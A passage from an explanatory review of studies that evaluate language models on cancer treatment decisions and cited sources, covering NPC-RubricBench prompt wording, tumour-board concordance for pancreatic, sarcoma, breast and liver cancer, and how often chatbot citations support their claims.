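An answer that recommended standard chemotherapy without mentioning the cirrhosis would lose marks here, even though it would satisfy a grader who checked only whether the treatment was in the guideline.

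For decision quality, evidence grounding and status determination, a met item counts 1, a partly met item 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. The score is the total divided by the number of items, times 100, with a minimum of zero. One follow-up answer met one of seven decision items, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 100 × (1 + 1.5) ÷ 7 = 35.7.

Faithfulness and safety items are pass or fail, so an answer can score well on them by saying very little. In the work-up phase, one small Qwen model averaged 98.1 for safety but only 12.5 for decision quality, because it left out 82% of what it should have recommended.

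### Three requests about the same patient

The team gave 30 models three versions of each request. In the treatment phase, translated from Chinese, they were:

- *Broad*: "assess the patient's current situation and state what should be done next"
- *Focused*: "state the patient's next overall treatment strategy and its main treatment components"
- *Elaborated*: give the next treatment plan under five headings, namely the overall strategy, radiotherapy, chemotherapy, immunotherapy or other drug treatment, and adjustments for the patient's tolerance and other illnesses

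The broad request was the same in all six phases, while the focused and elaborated ones changed with the task. The patient's record, the rubric items and the general instructions stayed fixed. The general instructions always included an instruction to follow the NCCN guidelines on treatment, so naming NCCN can't explain any difference between the requests, though it might explain differences between the 2023 templates.

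Compared with the focused request, the broad one lowered average decision quality in all 30 models, by a median of 10.48 points out of 100. The elaborated request raised it in 28 models, by a median of 2.17 points, but lowered average evidence faithfulness in 28 models and average safety adherence in 19.

The result for safety is weak, because 30 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 11 about 20% of the time. A split of 28 to 2 would almost never happen by chance if the models were independent, but many of them are closely related. Fifteen are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and all eight of the medical models were built from a Qwen model, so a weakness shared by Qwen models could show up in 23 of the 30.

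The effect on decision quality varied greatly between phases. The table shows how often a case scored higher or lower than it did with the focused request, averaged across the 30 models.

| Phase | Fell with broad request | Rose with elaborated request | Fell with elaborated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 88% | 40% | 34% |
| Diagnosis | 5% | 10% | 4% |
| Staging | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Treatment | 60% | 50% | 17% |
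| Toxicity | 49% | 49% | 33% |
| Follow-up | 76% | 38% | 43% |

Diagnosis hardly changed because the biopsy report usually settled it. A treatment plan has several parts, and a model given only a general request can easily leave some out.

The elaborated request helped most in the treatment and toxicity phases, where its headings closely matched the rubric. In the toxicity phase, for example, the oncologists wanted the type and grade of the side effect, its management, a plan for reassessment and any change to the cancer treatment, and the request asked for all of these. In the follow-up phase, decision quality fell slightly more often than it rose. The rubric gave credit for thyroid checks and attention to late side effects, but the request mentioned neither, and two of its three headings asked the model to summarise what had already happened.

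Part of the improvement therefore comes from telling the model what the graders are looking for. This still helps a doctor who knows which headings to list, but a patient or a less experienced doctor may not know that a treatment plan should cover, for example, the area to irradiate.

### Missing treatments and wrong treatments

Most of the mistakes in the earlier studies were things a model said, such as adding an unsuitable drug to a list. In NPC-RubricBench, treatment answers failed far more often by leaving something out. These are the shares of rubric items that the 30 models omitted or got wrong in response to the focused treatment request:

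| Treatment items about | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| The evidence | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| The patient's status | 29.0% | 3.6% |

A typical answer might propose a plausible overall strategy but omit the chemotherapy that should accompany radiotherapy, the areas the radiotherapy should cover, or an adjustment for a patient who can't tolerate the full treatment. The strategy was often easy to guess because it was the same in 116 of the 177 treatment cases, with chemotherapy first, then radiotherapy and chemotherapy together. Another 30 patients had a limitation such as poor kidney function, frailty or a strong personal preference, and for them a good answer depended on the details.

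For staging, by contrast, models omitted only 3.1% of the decision items but got 48.2% wrong. They misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted harmless-looking lymph nodes as cancerous or misapplied the rules for combining the findings into a stage. Because treatment depends on stage, a doctor who relied on such an answer could choose treatment that is too strong or too weak.

Headings in a request can prompt a model to include items it would otherwise omit, but they can't correct a rule it has wrong. Gemini 3.1 omitted 20% of the decision items with the focused treatment request and got about 1% wrong. With the elaborated request, its decision quality rose for 145 of the 177 patients and fell for 8. GPT-5.1 had omitted fewer than 1% of the items with the focused request, and its score rose for 21 patients and fell for 23 with the elaborated one.

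In staging, by contrast, the elaborated request lowered decision quality about as often as it raised it. In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, the fuller answer put both the tumour and the lymph nodes in higher categories than the focused answer had, without enough evidence for either.

The distinction also matters when checking the answer, because an expert can spot a wrong drug by reading it but has to know what belongs there to notice a missing one. Under the scoring rule, an omission earns nothing and an error loses half an item. Whether that weighting is right depends on the case, since omitting the chemotherapy that should accompany radiotherapy could harm a patient more than misstating a minor detail.

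### High averages and broken safety requirements

Several models had excellent average scores in the treatment phase but still gave many answers that broke a safety requirement. These figures are for the focused request:

| Model | Decision quality | Safety adherence | Answers that broke at least one safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.8 | 97.7 | 14.1% |
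| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 94.6 | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B Instruct | 84.7 | 95.1 | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 30.5% |

Qwen3.6-27B averaged 95.1 for safety, but more than a quarter of its answers failed at least one requirement. These figures are consistent because each treatment case had about six safety items. If a model meets each item 95.1% of the time and failures are independent, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.951⁶ ≈ 26%, almost exactly the observed rate.

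Real errors may cluster, as noted with the earlier calculation about an answer with twenty claims, but here they apparently didn't. Most of the flawed answers must have broken just one requirement, so the failures were spread over many patients rather than concentrated in a few obviously bad answers. This makes them harder for a doctor to catch, because nearly everything else in each answer is right.

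The safety items for treatment gave equal weight to leaving out essential therapy, ignoring a patient's limitations, and presenting one option as the only one when others were acceptable. Some failures were not dangerous, so 26.6% is not the share of answers that would have harmed someone.

The two strongest models differed sharply in how often they invented or distorted facts. In the treatment phase, 19.8% of GPT-5.1's answers failed at least one faithfulness item, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. GPT-5.1 had the better decision score, so a hospital choosing between them on that score alone would have picked the model that misstated patients' records about seven times as often.

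### A fuller answer with an unconfirmed diagnosis

In one of the toxicity cases, the model's answer to the elaborated request was better in some ways than its answer to the focused request, and worse in others. It improved by grading the patient's mucositis (a painful inflammation of the lining of the mouth and throat) and adding a plan to reassess it. But it also presented unconfirmed oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, as a fact, and recommended interrupting the radiotherapy without first establishing whether treatment was still under way or whether the side effects justified a break. This advice was potentially serious because unplanned gaps in radiotherapy can give a tumour time to regrow.

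The request may have encouraged the mistake. It asked for the severity of the side effects and the resulting adjustment to the cancer treatment, which implies that the severity is known and an adjustment is necessary. The question "How ineffective is X?" in the study by Yun and colleagues has a similar problem, because it presupposes part of the answer.

Among treatment answers whose decision quality rose with the elaborated request, faithfulness fell in 24% and safety fell in 23%. Among toxicity answers whose decision quality rose, faithfulness fell in 30%. Zhang and colleagues chose which of these groups to highlight after seeing the overall results, and they report the figures descriptively, without a statistical test.

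Falls were about as common when the request became vaguer, so the percentages above may not be an effect of fuller answers. Among treatment answers whose decision quality fell with the broad request, faithfulness fell in about 22% and rose in about 16%, while safety fell in about 20% and rose in about 24%, according to the study's supplementary tables averaged across the models. A treatment case has only three faithfulness items on average, so one new error noticeably lowers the score. Many answers will gain or lose an item when the request changes in either direction.

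The 24% figure is therefore poor evidence that elaborated requests cause invented content. The fall in average faithfulness in 28 of the 30 models is better evidence, because random gains and losses would largely cancel out in an average. Zhang and colleagues report how many models became less faithful but not by how much, so the drop could be small.

### Did longer answers cause the trade-off?

An elaborated request usually produces a longer answer, with more claims that could be wrong. Faithfulness could therefore fall even if each claim was just as likely to be correct. The study does not adjust for length, so its results can't separate this effect from a real drop in the accuracy of individual claims.

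Results from the work-up phase suggest that the amount of content in an answer affects its scores. Answers in this phase score lower on safety if they draw premature conclusions or recommend needless or duplicate tests. Among work-up answers whose decision quality fell with the broad request, safety rose in about 37% and fell in about 10%. Answers to the broad request presumably listed fewer tests, so they missed more necessary ones but also recommended fewer unnecessary ones.

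Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the reverse problem with the focused work-up request. It scored 90.5 for decision quality, but 81% of its answers broke at least one safety requirement. A model that recommends every test a patient might need will rarely miss an important one, but some patients will have unnecessary tests.

If invented findings come from the length of the answer rather than from carelessness, a doctor might reduce them by asking for the same headings in fewer words, or by telling the model to mark anything that isn't in the record. NPC-RubricBench did not test either remedy.

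### A different task or a different wording?

The three requests ask for different things, so they are not just rewordings of the same question. If a doctor describes a patient with a suspicious lump and asks what should be done next, "a biopsy" is a sensible reply. But a full score under the rubric required much more, including scans for distant spread and blood tests, so an answer that named only the first step lost marks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score with the broad request means the answer covered less of a specific task, and that it may still have been a correct reply to the broader question.

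Sometimes the shorter reply was bad by any standard. In one work-up case, the answer to the broad request left out biopsy confirmation, the search for distant spread and routine blood tests, all of which the same model had included in its answer to the focused request. The model could evidently produce this information, but did so only when the request was more specific.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes *ambiguous* requests, which have more than one interpretation, from *underspecified* requests, which pose a clear problem but lack information needed to solve it. "How do you treat colon cancer?" is underspecified because the answer depends on the stage and the patient. The broad request in NPC-RubricBench is closer to ambiguous because it comes with the full record but leaves unclear whether the doctor wants the next step or a complete plan.

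An underspecified question needs more facts, which the person asking has to supply or the model has to ask for, while an ambiguous request needs only a clearer statement of what kind of answer the doctor wants. Ambiguity is also easier to notice because both readings are in the request. When the stage or age is missing, a model can guess it and sound just as confident.

To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher would have to keep the task the same. For example, "State the next treatment strategy and its main components" could become "Which treatment strategy comes next, and what are its main parts?" The drop of 10.48 points instead measures how much less of a task models complete when nobody tells them exactly what it is.

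*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found a similar drop outside medicine. It tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, with requests that left out or obscured important details. Even one missing detail lowered the share of rubric requirements that many reports met, and vaguer requests lowered it further. Removing limits on scope or obscuring technical terms hurt the reports more than removing the user's preferences did.

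However, the precision of the agents' citations did not change significantly, even with the vaguest requests. More detail therefore made those reports more complete without clearly making them less accurate, unlike in the cancer benchmark. But citation precision measures whether a source supports a claim, while the benchmark's evidence faithfulness measures whether the model made something up about the patient. An agent could cite every trial correctly and still say the patient has a condition that isn't in the record.

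### One answer to each request

Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so each comparison apparently rests on one answer to each request. The 24 models the team ran on its own computers used temperature zero, which reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it, as Horace He's experiment showed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both DeepSeek models ran at temperature 1, so identical requests could easily have produced different plans.

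Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the main result, because it would raise some scores and lower others, and over 941 decision points it could hardly lower the average in all 30 models. It matters much more for changes in individual cases. The published shares of answers whose scores rose or fell include some that would have changed if the team had sent the same request again. The number of these is unknown, particularly for Claude and DeepSeek.

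### How well the AI judge matched the experts

GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged every item. To check its ratings, three clinicians independently graded 108 answers from 12 cases without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. The judge's ratings matched a clinician's 80.1% of the time, and the clinicians' ratings matched one another's 84.0% of the time.

The two figures are close, but the gap between them isn't spread evenly:

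| Score | Judge and clinicians agreed | Clinicians agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Evidence grounding | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Status determination | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| All five scores | 80.1% | 84.0% |

On these three scores, the judge did nearly as well as another clinician would have. Most of the overall gap must therefore come from faithfulness and safety, where the judge agreed with the clinicians 84.8% and 91.2% of the time. If the sample had the same mix of items as the whole benchmark, the clinicians must have agreed with one another on about 97% of the faithfulness and safety items. So the judge fell furthest short of the clinicians on the two scores behind the apparent trade-off.

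Agreement on safety also looks better than it is, because most answers pass most safety items. If the judge and the clinicians each passed 90% of them, agreement of 91.2% would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5. (The 90% is a round number for illustration. The models' average safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1.)

Random grading mistakes would blur the difference between the requests, not create one. It would be more worrying if the judge wrongly reported more violations in long answers, because that would exaggerate how many violations the elaborated request adds. If the judge instead misses more violations in long answers, the elaborated request adds more than the published results show. The clinicians graded answers to all three requests, so comparing the judge's mistakes across requests could settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report agreement only by score and by phase.

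### One cancer in two hospitals

The models' scores were similar at the two hospitals. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, agreement was 0.95 for decision quality and 0.96 for safety, but only 0.77 for faithfulness. The second hospital contributed 54 patients, and both hospitals are in the same city, so this is a fairly weak test of whether the results hold at other hospitals.

The pattern could differ in other cancers. Nasopharyngeal carcinoma has its own staging rules, which the models often misapplied, and none of the 130 patients in the staging phase had distant spread. When a cancer has spread, doctors may need to choose among many drugs, and a heading for "other drug treatment" could lead a model to suggest one that doesn't suit the patient. The team also deliberately added less common situations, so the failure rates are not estimates of how often a model would make mistakes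 in routine care at either hospital.

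## Agreement on strategy and errors in added recommendations for pancreatic cancer

Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for every patient in their nasopharyngeal cancer study, which few hospitals could do. A simpler test is to compare a chatbot's overall strategy with the tumour board's decision and have specialists judge its other recommendations. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* (Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues, 2026) did this for 45 patients with newly diagnosed or suspected pancreatic cancer. The researchers enrolled the patients at a Hamburg university hospital between September 2024 and March 2025, as the board discussed their cases.

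### Four strategies and one prompt

After each meeting, the team copied the patient's details, including blood tests, full scan reports and whether the tumour looked removable, from the board's referral form to a standard sheet. They uploaded the sheet to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and asked for a recommendation for the tumour board, using the same wording each time. They started a new conversation for each patient and used the first answer without asking again.

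A reviewer sorted the recommendations of both the board and GPT-4 into four strategies:

- surgery, either to remove the tumour or to explore whether removal is possible
- neoadjuvant therapy, which is treatment such as chemotherapy before an operation
- palliative drug treatment, which aims to control the cancer rather than cure it
- further tests before any decision

Two recommendations counted as agreeing if they fell into the same category, even if the drugs differed. GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the board's for 33 of the 45 patients (73.3%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64.

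The board's most common choice was surgery, for 19 patients, so a program that always answered "surgery" would have scored only 42%.

GPT-4 agreed with about nine in ten of the board's decisions to give neoadjuvant or palliative treatment, but with only 12 of its 19 decisions to operate and 3 of its 6 decisions to order further tests.

### From 33 patients to 25

GPT-4 made further recommendations in 28 of the 33 answers with the right strategy. Clinical experts rated these additions relevant and accurate for 20 patients, partially relevant for 5 and irrelevant for 3.

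The experts therefore marked nothing down for 25 of the 45 patients (20 + 5), or 56%. Gehrisch and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their counts, as do the others in this table.

| What counts as a success | Patients | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy matched | 33 | 73% |
| It matched, and no addition was irrelevant | 30 | 67% |
| It matched, and the experts marked down no addition | 25 | 56% |
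| It matched, and the experts fully approved an addition | 20 | 44% |

The 56% could overstate how good the answers were, because an answer with no additions passes even if it leaves out something important. It could also understate it, because an irrelevant suggestion may do no harm. The article gives the ratings without describing the additions, so a needless blood test and an unsuitable drug could have received the same mark. The experts rated additions only where the strategy had matched, which may have made them more lenient.

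With so few patients, the true rate behind the 56% could be anywhere from about 41% to 69%.

### What 41 abstracts changed

The team next searched leading journals for randomised trials of pancreatic cancer treatment, gave GPT-4 the abstracts of the 41 studies found, and asked it to reconsider. Agreement with the board stayed at 33 of 45. GPT-4 changed its strategy for only one patient, and neither its old nor its new choice matched the board's.

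With the abstracts, the model made new additions for 25 of the 33 patients on whom it agreed with the board, all of which a doctor would need to check. The experts rated 21 of these additions relevant and accurate and marked down the other four. That is 84%, compared with 71% in the first round, but a gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. After the first round, 25 patients had nothing marked down. That number stays the same if the four patients with newly marked-down additions had already received a flawed one in the first round, and falls to 21, or 47% of all patients, if none of them had.

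GPT-4 never cited 31 of the 41 abstracts. It cited three others, all published in 2024, nine times each. A model can use a study without citing it, though, and many of the trials would have been irrelevant to any one patient.

The abstracts may have made so little difference partly because GPT-4's first answer was still in the conversation and the model repeated it. GPT-4o changed its answers far more often when Jo and colleagues repeated questions in new sessions, although their study used different patients and choices. Supplying the abstracts in a new conversation would have been a better test.

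Another reason is that many of the disagreements turned on facts about the patient, which no trial abstract could supply.

### Disagreements that began with the referral form

Gehrisch and colleagues traced three of the 12 disagreements to incomplete or incorrect referrals. In one, doctors had tried and failed three times to get a usable biopsy, but this wasn't on the referral form. The board recommended neoadjuvant therapy, and GPT-4 recommended a biopsy. Doctors normally want a biopsy result before they start chemotherapy, so GPT-4's answer was sensible given the information it had.

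In another case, the form wrongly recorded that the cancer had spread to distant organs. The scan showed only an unclear spot in the lung, and the board wanted keyhole surgery to find out what it was. GPT-4 recommended palliative treatment, which would have been a serious mistake because the cancer might still have been curable. The incorrect form does not fully excuse this recommendation, since GPT-4 also had the full scan report.

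A third disagreement was more clearly an error by GPT-4. According to the scan report, the images were too poor to show whether surgeons could remove the tumour. The board asked for a new scan, but GPT-4 recommended going ahead with surgery.

The team found no evident cause for five disagreements. In three of these, the board chose surgery and GPT-4 wanted more tests first.

### How often boards disagree with one another

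Grading a chatbot against one board assumes that another board would have made the same decision. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 21 boards in Germany and Austria that had all judged the same five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers in tissues such as muscle and fat. In one case, the most popular plan had the support of only three boards, so no chatbot could have matched more than three of the 21, and two boards picked at random would have agreed at most 10% of the time. Even in the case with the most agreement, only 13 boards chose the same plan.

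The boards agreed more on the types of treatment than on their order. In the case where only three boards shared a plan, ten wanted some combination of surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

Specialists in pancreatic cancer disagree too. In *Consensus in determining the resectability of locally progressed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, five experienced surgeons studied the scans of 200 patients. They agreed poorly on whether the tumour had grown into nearby veins, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.29, but well on its contact with arteries. Kirkegård (2021) reports that six boards reassessed the same 18 patients after two years and often changed their decisions, partly because practice had shifted towards chemotherapy before surgery.

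A board can also be wrong. Masthoff, Zipser and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, reviewed the treatment of 106 patients with liver cancer and judged some of the board's decisions incorrect in retrospect. The board had probably overlooked information in the patients' files. For 15 of these patients, one of the models had recommended a correct or acceptable treatment. In the gynaecological study by Asoglu and colleagues, specialists gave the top mark to 71.4% of the board's recommendations and 56.8% of ChatGPT-5's.

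The 73% in Hamburg therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with one group of specialists. GPT-4 may have recommended a reasonable alternative in some of the 12 mismatches, and it and the specialists may both have been wrong in some of the 33 matches.

### The right treatments in the wrong order

Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) graded the details more closely in *When AI joins the table*. They gave ChatGPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma at a hospital in Tübingen, Germany. (The abstract says 152, but the team used 13 of those to develop the prompt and excluded one with incomplete records.) The prompt told the model to extract the key facts from each letter and then recommend treatment under the German guideline. Two sarcoma specialists compared five parts of each answer with the board's decision.

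| Part of the answer | Patients | Full marks | Partial marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 129 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Types of treatment | 138 | 64% | 25% | 12% |
| Order and timing | 138 | 77% | not available | 23% |
| Chemotherapy drugs | 64 | 72% | not available | 28% |
| Use of the patient's history and condition | 138 | 86% | 12% | 3% |

ChatGPT-4o got the types of treatment at least partly right for 122 patients and entirely wrong for 16, but it got the order or timing wrong for 32. So for at least 16 patients, it recommended at least partly suitable treatments in the wrong order or at the wrong time. Operating first on a large, aggressive sarcoma, for example, removes the chance to shrink the tumour beforehand. Specialists could grade the choice of chemotherapy for 64 patients, and it was incorrect or non-standard for 18 of them.

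ChatGPT-4o was best at accounting for the patient's history and condition. This could make its answers too persuasive, because a plan that mentions a patient's earlier treatment and other illnesses looks carefully tailored even if the drugs are wrong.

The specialists also searched for invented facts and plausible but false statements, and found them in only four cases. In one, the model assumed that the patient had already had surgery, so it recommended radiotherapy after surgery instead of before. A grader who looked only for these problems would have missed most of the errors in treatment order and drugs.

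Some of those errors may be less serious than they look, because sarcoma boards often disagree about the order of treatments. The team also entered all the cases in one long chat, so earlier cases could have influenced the advice for later ones.

The same pattern appears in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards*, which compared ChatGPT-4o's advice with a tumor board's for 98 patients, most of them with prostate cancer. The model's advice fully matched the board's for 55 patients, was correct but incomplete for 23, mixed correct and wrong recommendations for 18, and completely contradicted the board's for only two. Its success rate is 98% if any correct advice counts, or 56% if the whole answer has to match.

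*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports an even wider gap. One version of an older lung cancer program matched the actual treatment exactly for 27% of patients and at least partly for 76%.

### Newer models, scored part by part

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models still make mistakes in the details. Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, asked GPT-5.5 to make eight decisions for each of 86 patients. It matched the reference for 625 of the 688 decisions (90.8%). All its answers about hormone therapy, radiotherapy and targeted drugs matched, compared with 72 of 86 for chemotherapy before surgery and 69 of 86 for breast reconstruction.

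A patient needs all eight decisions to fit together, but the article doesn't report how many patients had a complete match. The 63 mismatches could have affected between 17 and 63 patients, so GPT-5.5 matched the whole plan for between 27% and 80% of patients. If the mismatches were independent, the figure would be about 45%.

The perfect scores call for some caution because the team based the reference answers for those treatments on guidelines and had a surgeon confirm them. The case summaries also revealed whether a patient had received treatment before surgery, which gave away the answer to the chemotherapy question. GPT-5.5 still answered that question incorrectly in 14 cases. Many of the mismatches on reconstruction may have been matters of preference.

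This study and the one in Hamburg each used only one wording, so neither can show whether a different prompt would have changed the advice. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* tested several prompts on GPT-5, using cases from 100 patients with gastrointestinal cancers. Agreement with the board was 78% to 84% when the model played individual specialists and 83% when it simulated a whole board. The choice of role apparently had little effect on overall agreement, but advice for individual patients can change even when the totals are similar, as it did in the aneurysm study by Narayan and colleagues.

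Masthoff and colleagues compared a short prompt with a long one and scored the supporting details separately. Both prompts asked for measures of liver function, the stage of the cancer and a treatment. The long one also supplied formulas for two of the measures and rules for staging. These are the error rates for GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested:

| Error | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
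| Wrong MELD score (liver function) | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Wrong ALBI grade (liver function) | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Wrong stage | 13.2% | 25.5% |
| Wrong treatment | 17.0% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4 made more errors in the details with the long prompt than with the short one, but slightly fewer in the treatment. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the team doesn't mention repeating any prompt, so run-to-run variation may explain some of them. The long prompt had helped older models. GPT-4, for example, got the MELD score wrong for 88.7% of patients with the short prompt and 21.7% with the long one.

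Some of GPT-5.4's staging errors may have come from an added instruction to consider the patient's general fitness only if the tumour was causing symptoms. Errors in judging clinical information, which includes fitness, rose from at most 5 with the short prompt to 15 with the long one.

With the long prompt, GPT-5.4 got the stage wrong for 27 patients and the treatment wrong for 14, so at least 13 patients received a correct or acceptable treatment recommendation alongside the wrong stage. This can happen because the same treatment can suit more than one stage. But a doctor who used the wrong stage to estimate survival could still mislead the patient.

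## Whether cited sources and stated reasons support the answer

An AI answer can recommend the right treatment but state the wrong cancer stage, as in the liver cancer study by Masthoff and colleagues. It can also cite a source that doesn't support the advice, or give a reason that doesn't hold. The last two errors are easy to miss because readers use sources and reasons to decide whether to believe the rest of an answer.

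### How SourceCheckup tests a citation

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a program called SourceCheckup to find out whether the web pages that chatbots cite back up their answers. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question about it. The team used 1,200 pages.
2. A chatbot answers the question and lists its sources.
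3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. A sentence on how often a gene variant causes disease in men and in women, for instance, becomes two statements.
4. The program downloads the cited pages, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every page.

A statement counts as supported if at least one of the cited pages backs it, even if the chatbot cited a different one for it. An answer counts as fully supported only if every statement in it is supported. Because the test compares statements only with the cited pages, it can pass a false statement copied accurately from a page that is wrong and fail a true one that none of the pages contains.

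Three doctors checked GPT-4's verdicts on whether pages supported statements by judging 284 pairs of statements and pages themselves. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority on 88% of the pairs. It agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time on average, which is also how often the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors then reviewed 110 pairs involving statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and confirmed 105 of the verdicts.

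| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

The four models without web search had to write web addresses from memory, and many of the addresses did not work. Web search solved that problem, but almost half of GPT-4's answers with search still contained at least one unsupported statement.

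Unsupported statements in GPT-4's answers with web search were clustered in certain answers. More than a fifth of the answers cited nothing, so none of their statements were supported. Among the answers that cited sources, at least two-thirds were fully supported. Answers contained about six statements each, so if statements had lacked support independently of one another, only about 10% of all answers would have been fully supported. The actual share was much higher.

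These models are from early 2024. The study's 2025 journal version covered seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the journal version found that 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported, and that about 30% of statements lacked support even for GPT-4o with web search.

### Questions from a patient forum

How often the cited sources fully supported an answer depended heavily on the kind of question. When GPT-4 with web search answered questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, its sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers. For questions based on posts in r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, the figure was around 30%. Questions based on UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, were also harder than the Mayo Clinic ones.

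The content of the questions probably affected the quality of the sources more than any difference between patients' and experts' wording. GPT-4 wrote all the questions, so few can have kept a patient's exact words, and the Mayo Clinic also writes for patients. A question drawn from a Mayo Clinic page has its answer on that page, and GPT-4 with web search cited the Mayo Clinic more than any other site. A forum question may have no clear answer, or may need several sources. Wu and colleagues also suggest that forum questions may contain false assumptions that the models accept, like those in *Cancer-Myth*.

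To isolate the effect of wording on citations, a researcher would have to ask the same question in a patient's words and in a doctor's, then compare the sources cited. The plain and technical questions in the study by Yun and colleagues would suit this comparison, but the models they tested could only cite abstracts already in the prompt.

Asking for sources in the prompt clearly affects whether chatbots give them. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on questions about surgery. All nine gave references when the prompt requested them, but four, including ChatGPT-5, gave none otherwise.

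Longer questions may be more likely to get AI answers without citations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. Questions averaged 74 words when the overview cited nothing (327 cases) and 41 words when it cited sources. Overviews also lacked citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. Long questions tend to be complicated, so length itself may not be the cause. Either way, a patient who explains their situation in full is more likely to get an answer with no sources to check.

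### Three questions about one citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. All three matter if the chatbot defends its mistaken advice for the invented patient with stage III colon cancer by writing that "bevacizumab with chemotherapy prolongs survival in colon cancer" and citing a trial.

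- **Does the trial exist?** If the chatbot made it up, a quick search will probably expose it.
- **Does it say this?** The MOSAIC trial exists, but it tested oxaliplatin, not bevacizumab. To notice the mismatch, the patient would have to open the article.
- **Does it apply to this patient?** In some trials, bevacizumab did prolong survival for people whose colon cancer had spread to distant organs. One of these would be a real source that supports the sentence, but this patient's cancer has not spread that far.

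SourceCheckup would pass a citation of that last kind because it compares statements with pages without using any information about the patient. To notice the problem, a reader has to know that stage matters here, and a patient who relies on a chatbot for treatment advice may well not know that.

A source can also be real and on topic but come from someone with a commercial interest. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on questions about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links the chatbots gave, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments.

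### Citations in recent cancer answers

In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026, and requested references after each answer.

| | ChatGPT-4o, 2024 | ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 53 of 61 | 57 of 61 |
| High-quality sources | 77.4% | 96.9% |
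| Sources that fully supported the claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Sources that did not support the claims at all | 0 of 261 | 6 of 228 |

Neither version of ChatGPT invented a reference. The newer one chose much more reputable sources, but they supported its claims only slightly more often, and that improvement could be due to chance. In one case, ChatGPT compared radiotherapy with surveillance (regular check-ups without immediate treatment) and cited a trial of two radiotherapy doses. Everyone in that kind of trial receives radiotherapy, so the results can't show how patients do without it.

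The six unsupported sources came from six different answers, five of which the two urologists had rated fully accurate. Three of the four answers that were not fully accurate contained no unsupported sources. Checking for unsupported sources was therefore a poor way to tell whether the advice was accurate.

Agnoli and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, though not specifically for cancer. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation. They found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. AI programs graded both, and their mistakes could have hidden a weak relationship.

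Results for other cancers vary. In *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions*, 156 of the 548 links that GPT-5.2 gave (28.5%) were incorrect or inaccessible. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline, 40 of which needed references. With web search, 95.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links supported its claims, according to an AI judge. But Claude met only 52.5% of the requirements for a suitable type of source, such as a peer-reviewed article, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.

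Web search did not make the answers more complete either. GPT-5's score went from 73.8 to 72.8 out of 100 when the team turned search on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 66.8 to 63.9. Neither change was statistically significant. One model correctly described the phases of clinical trials without search but left them out when search was on.

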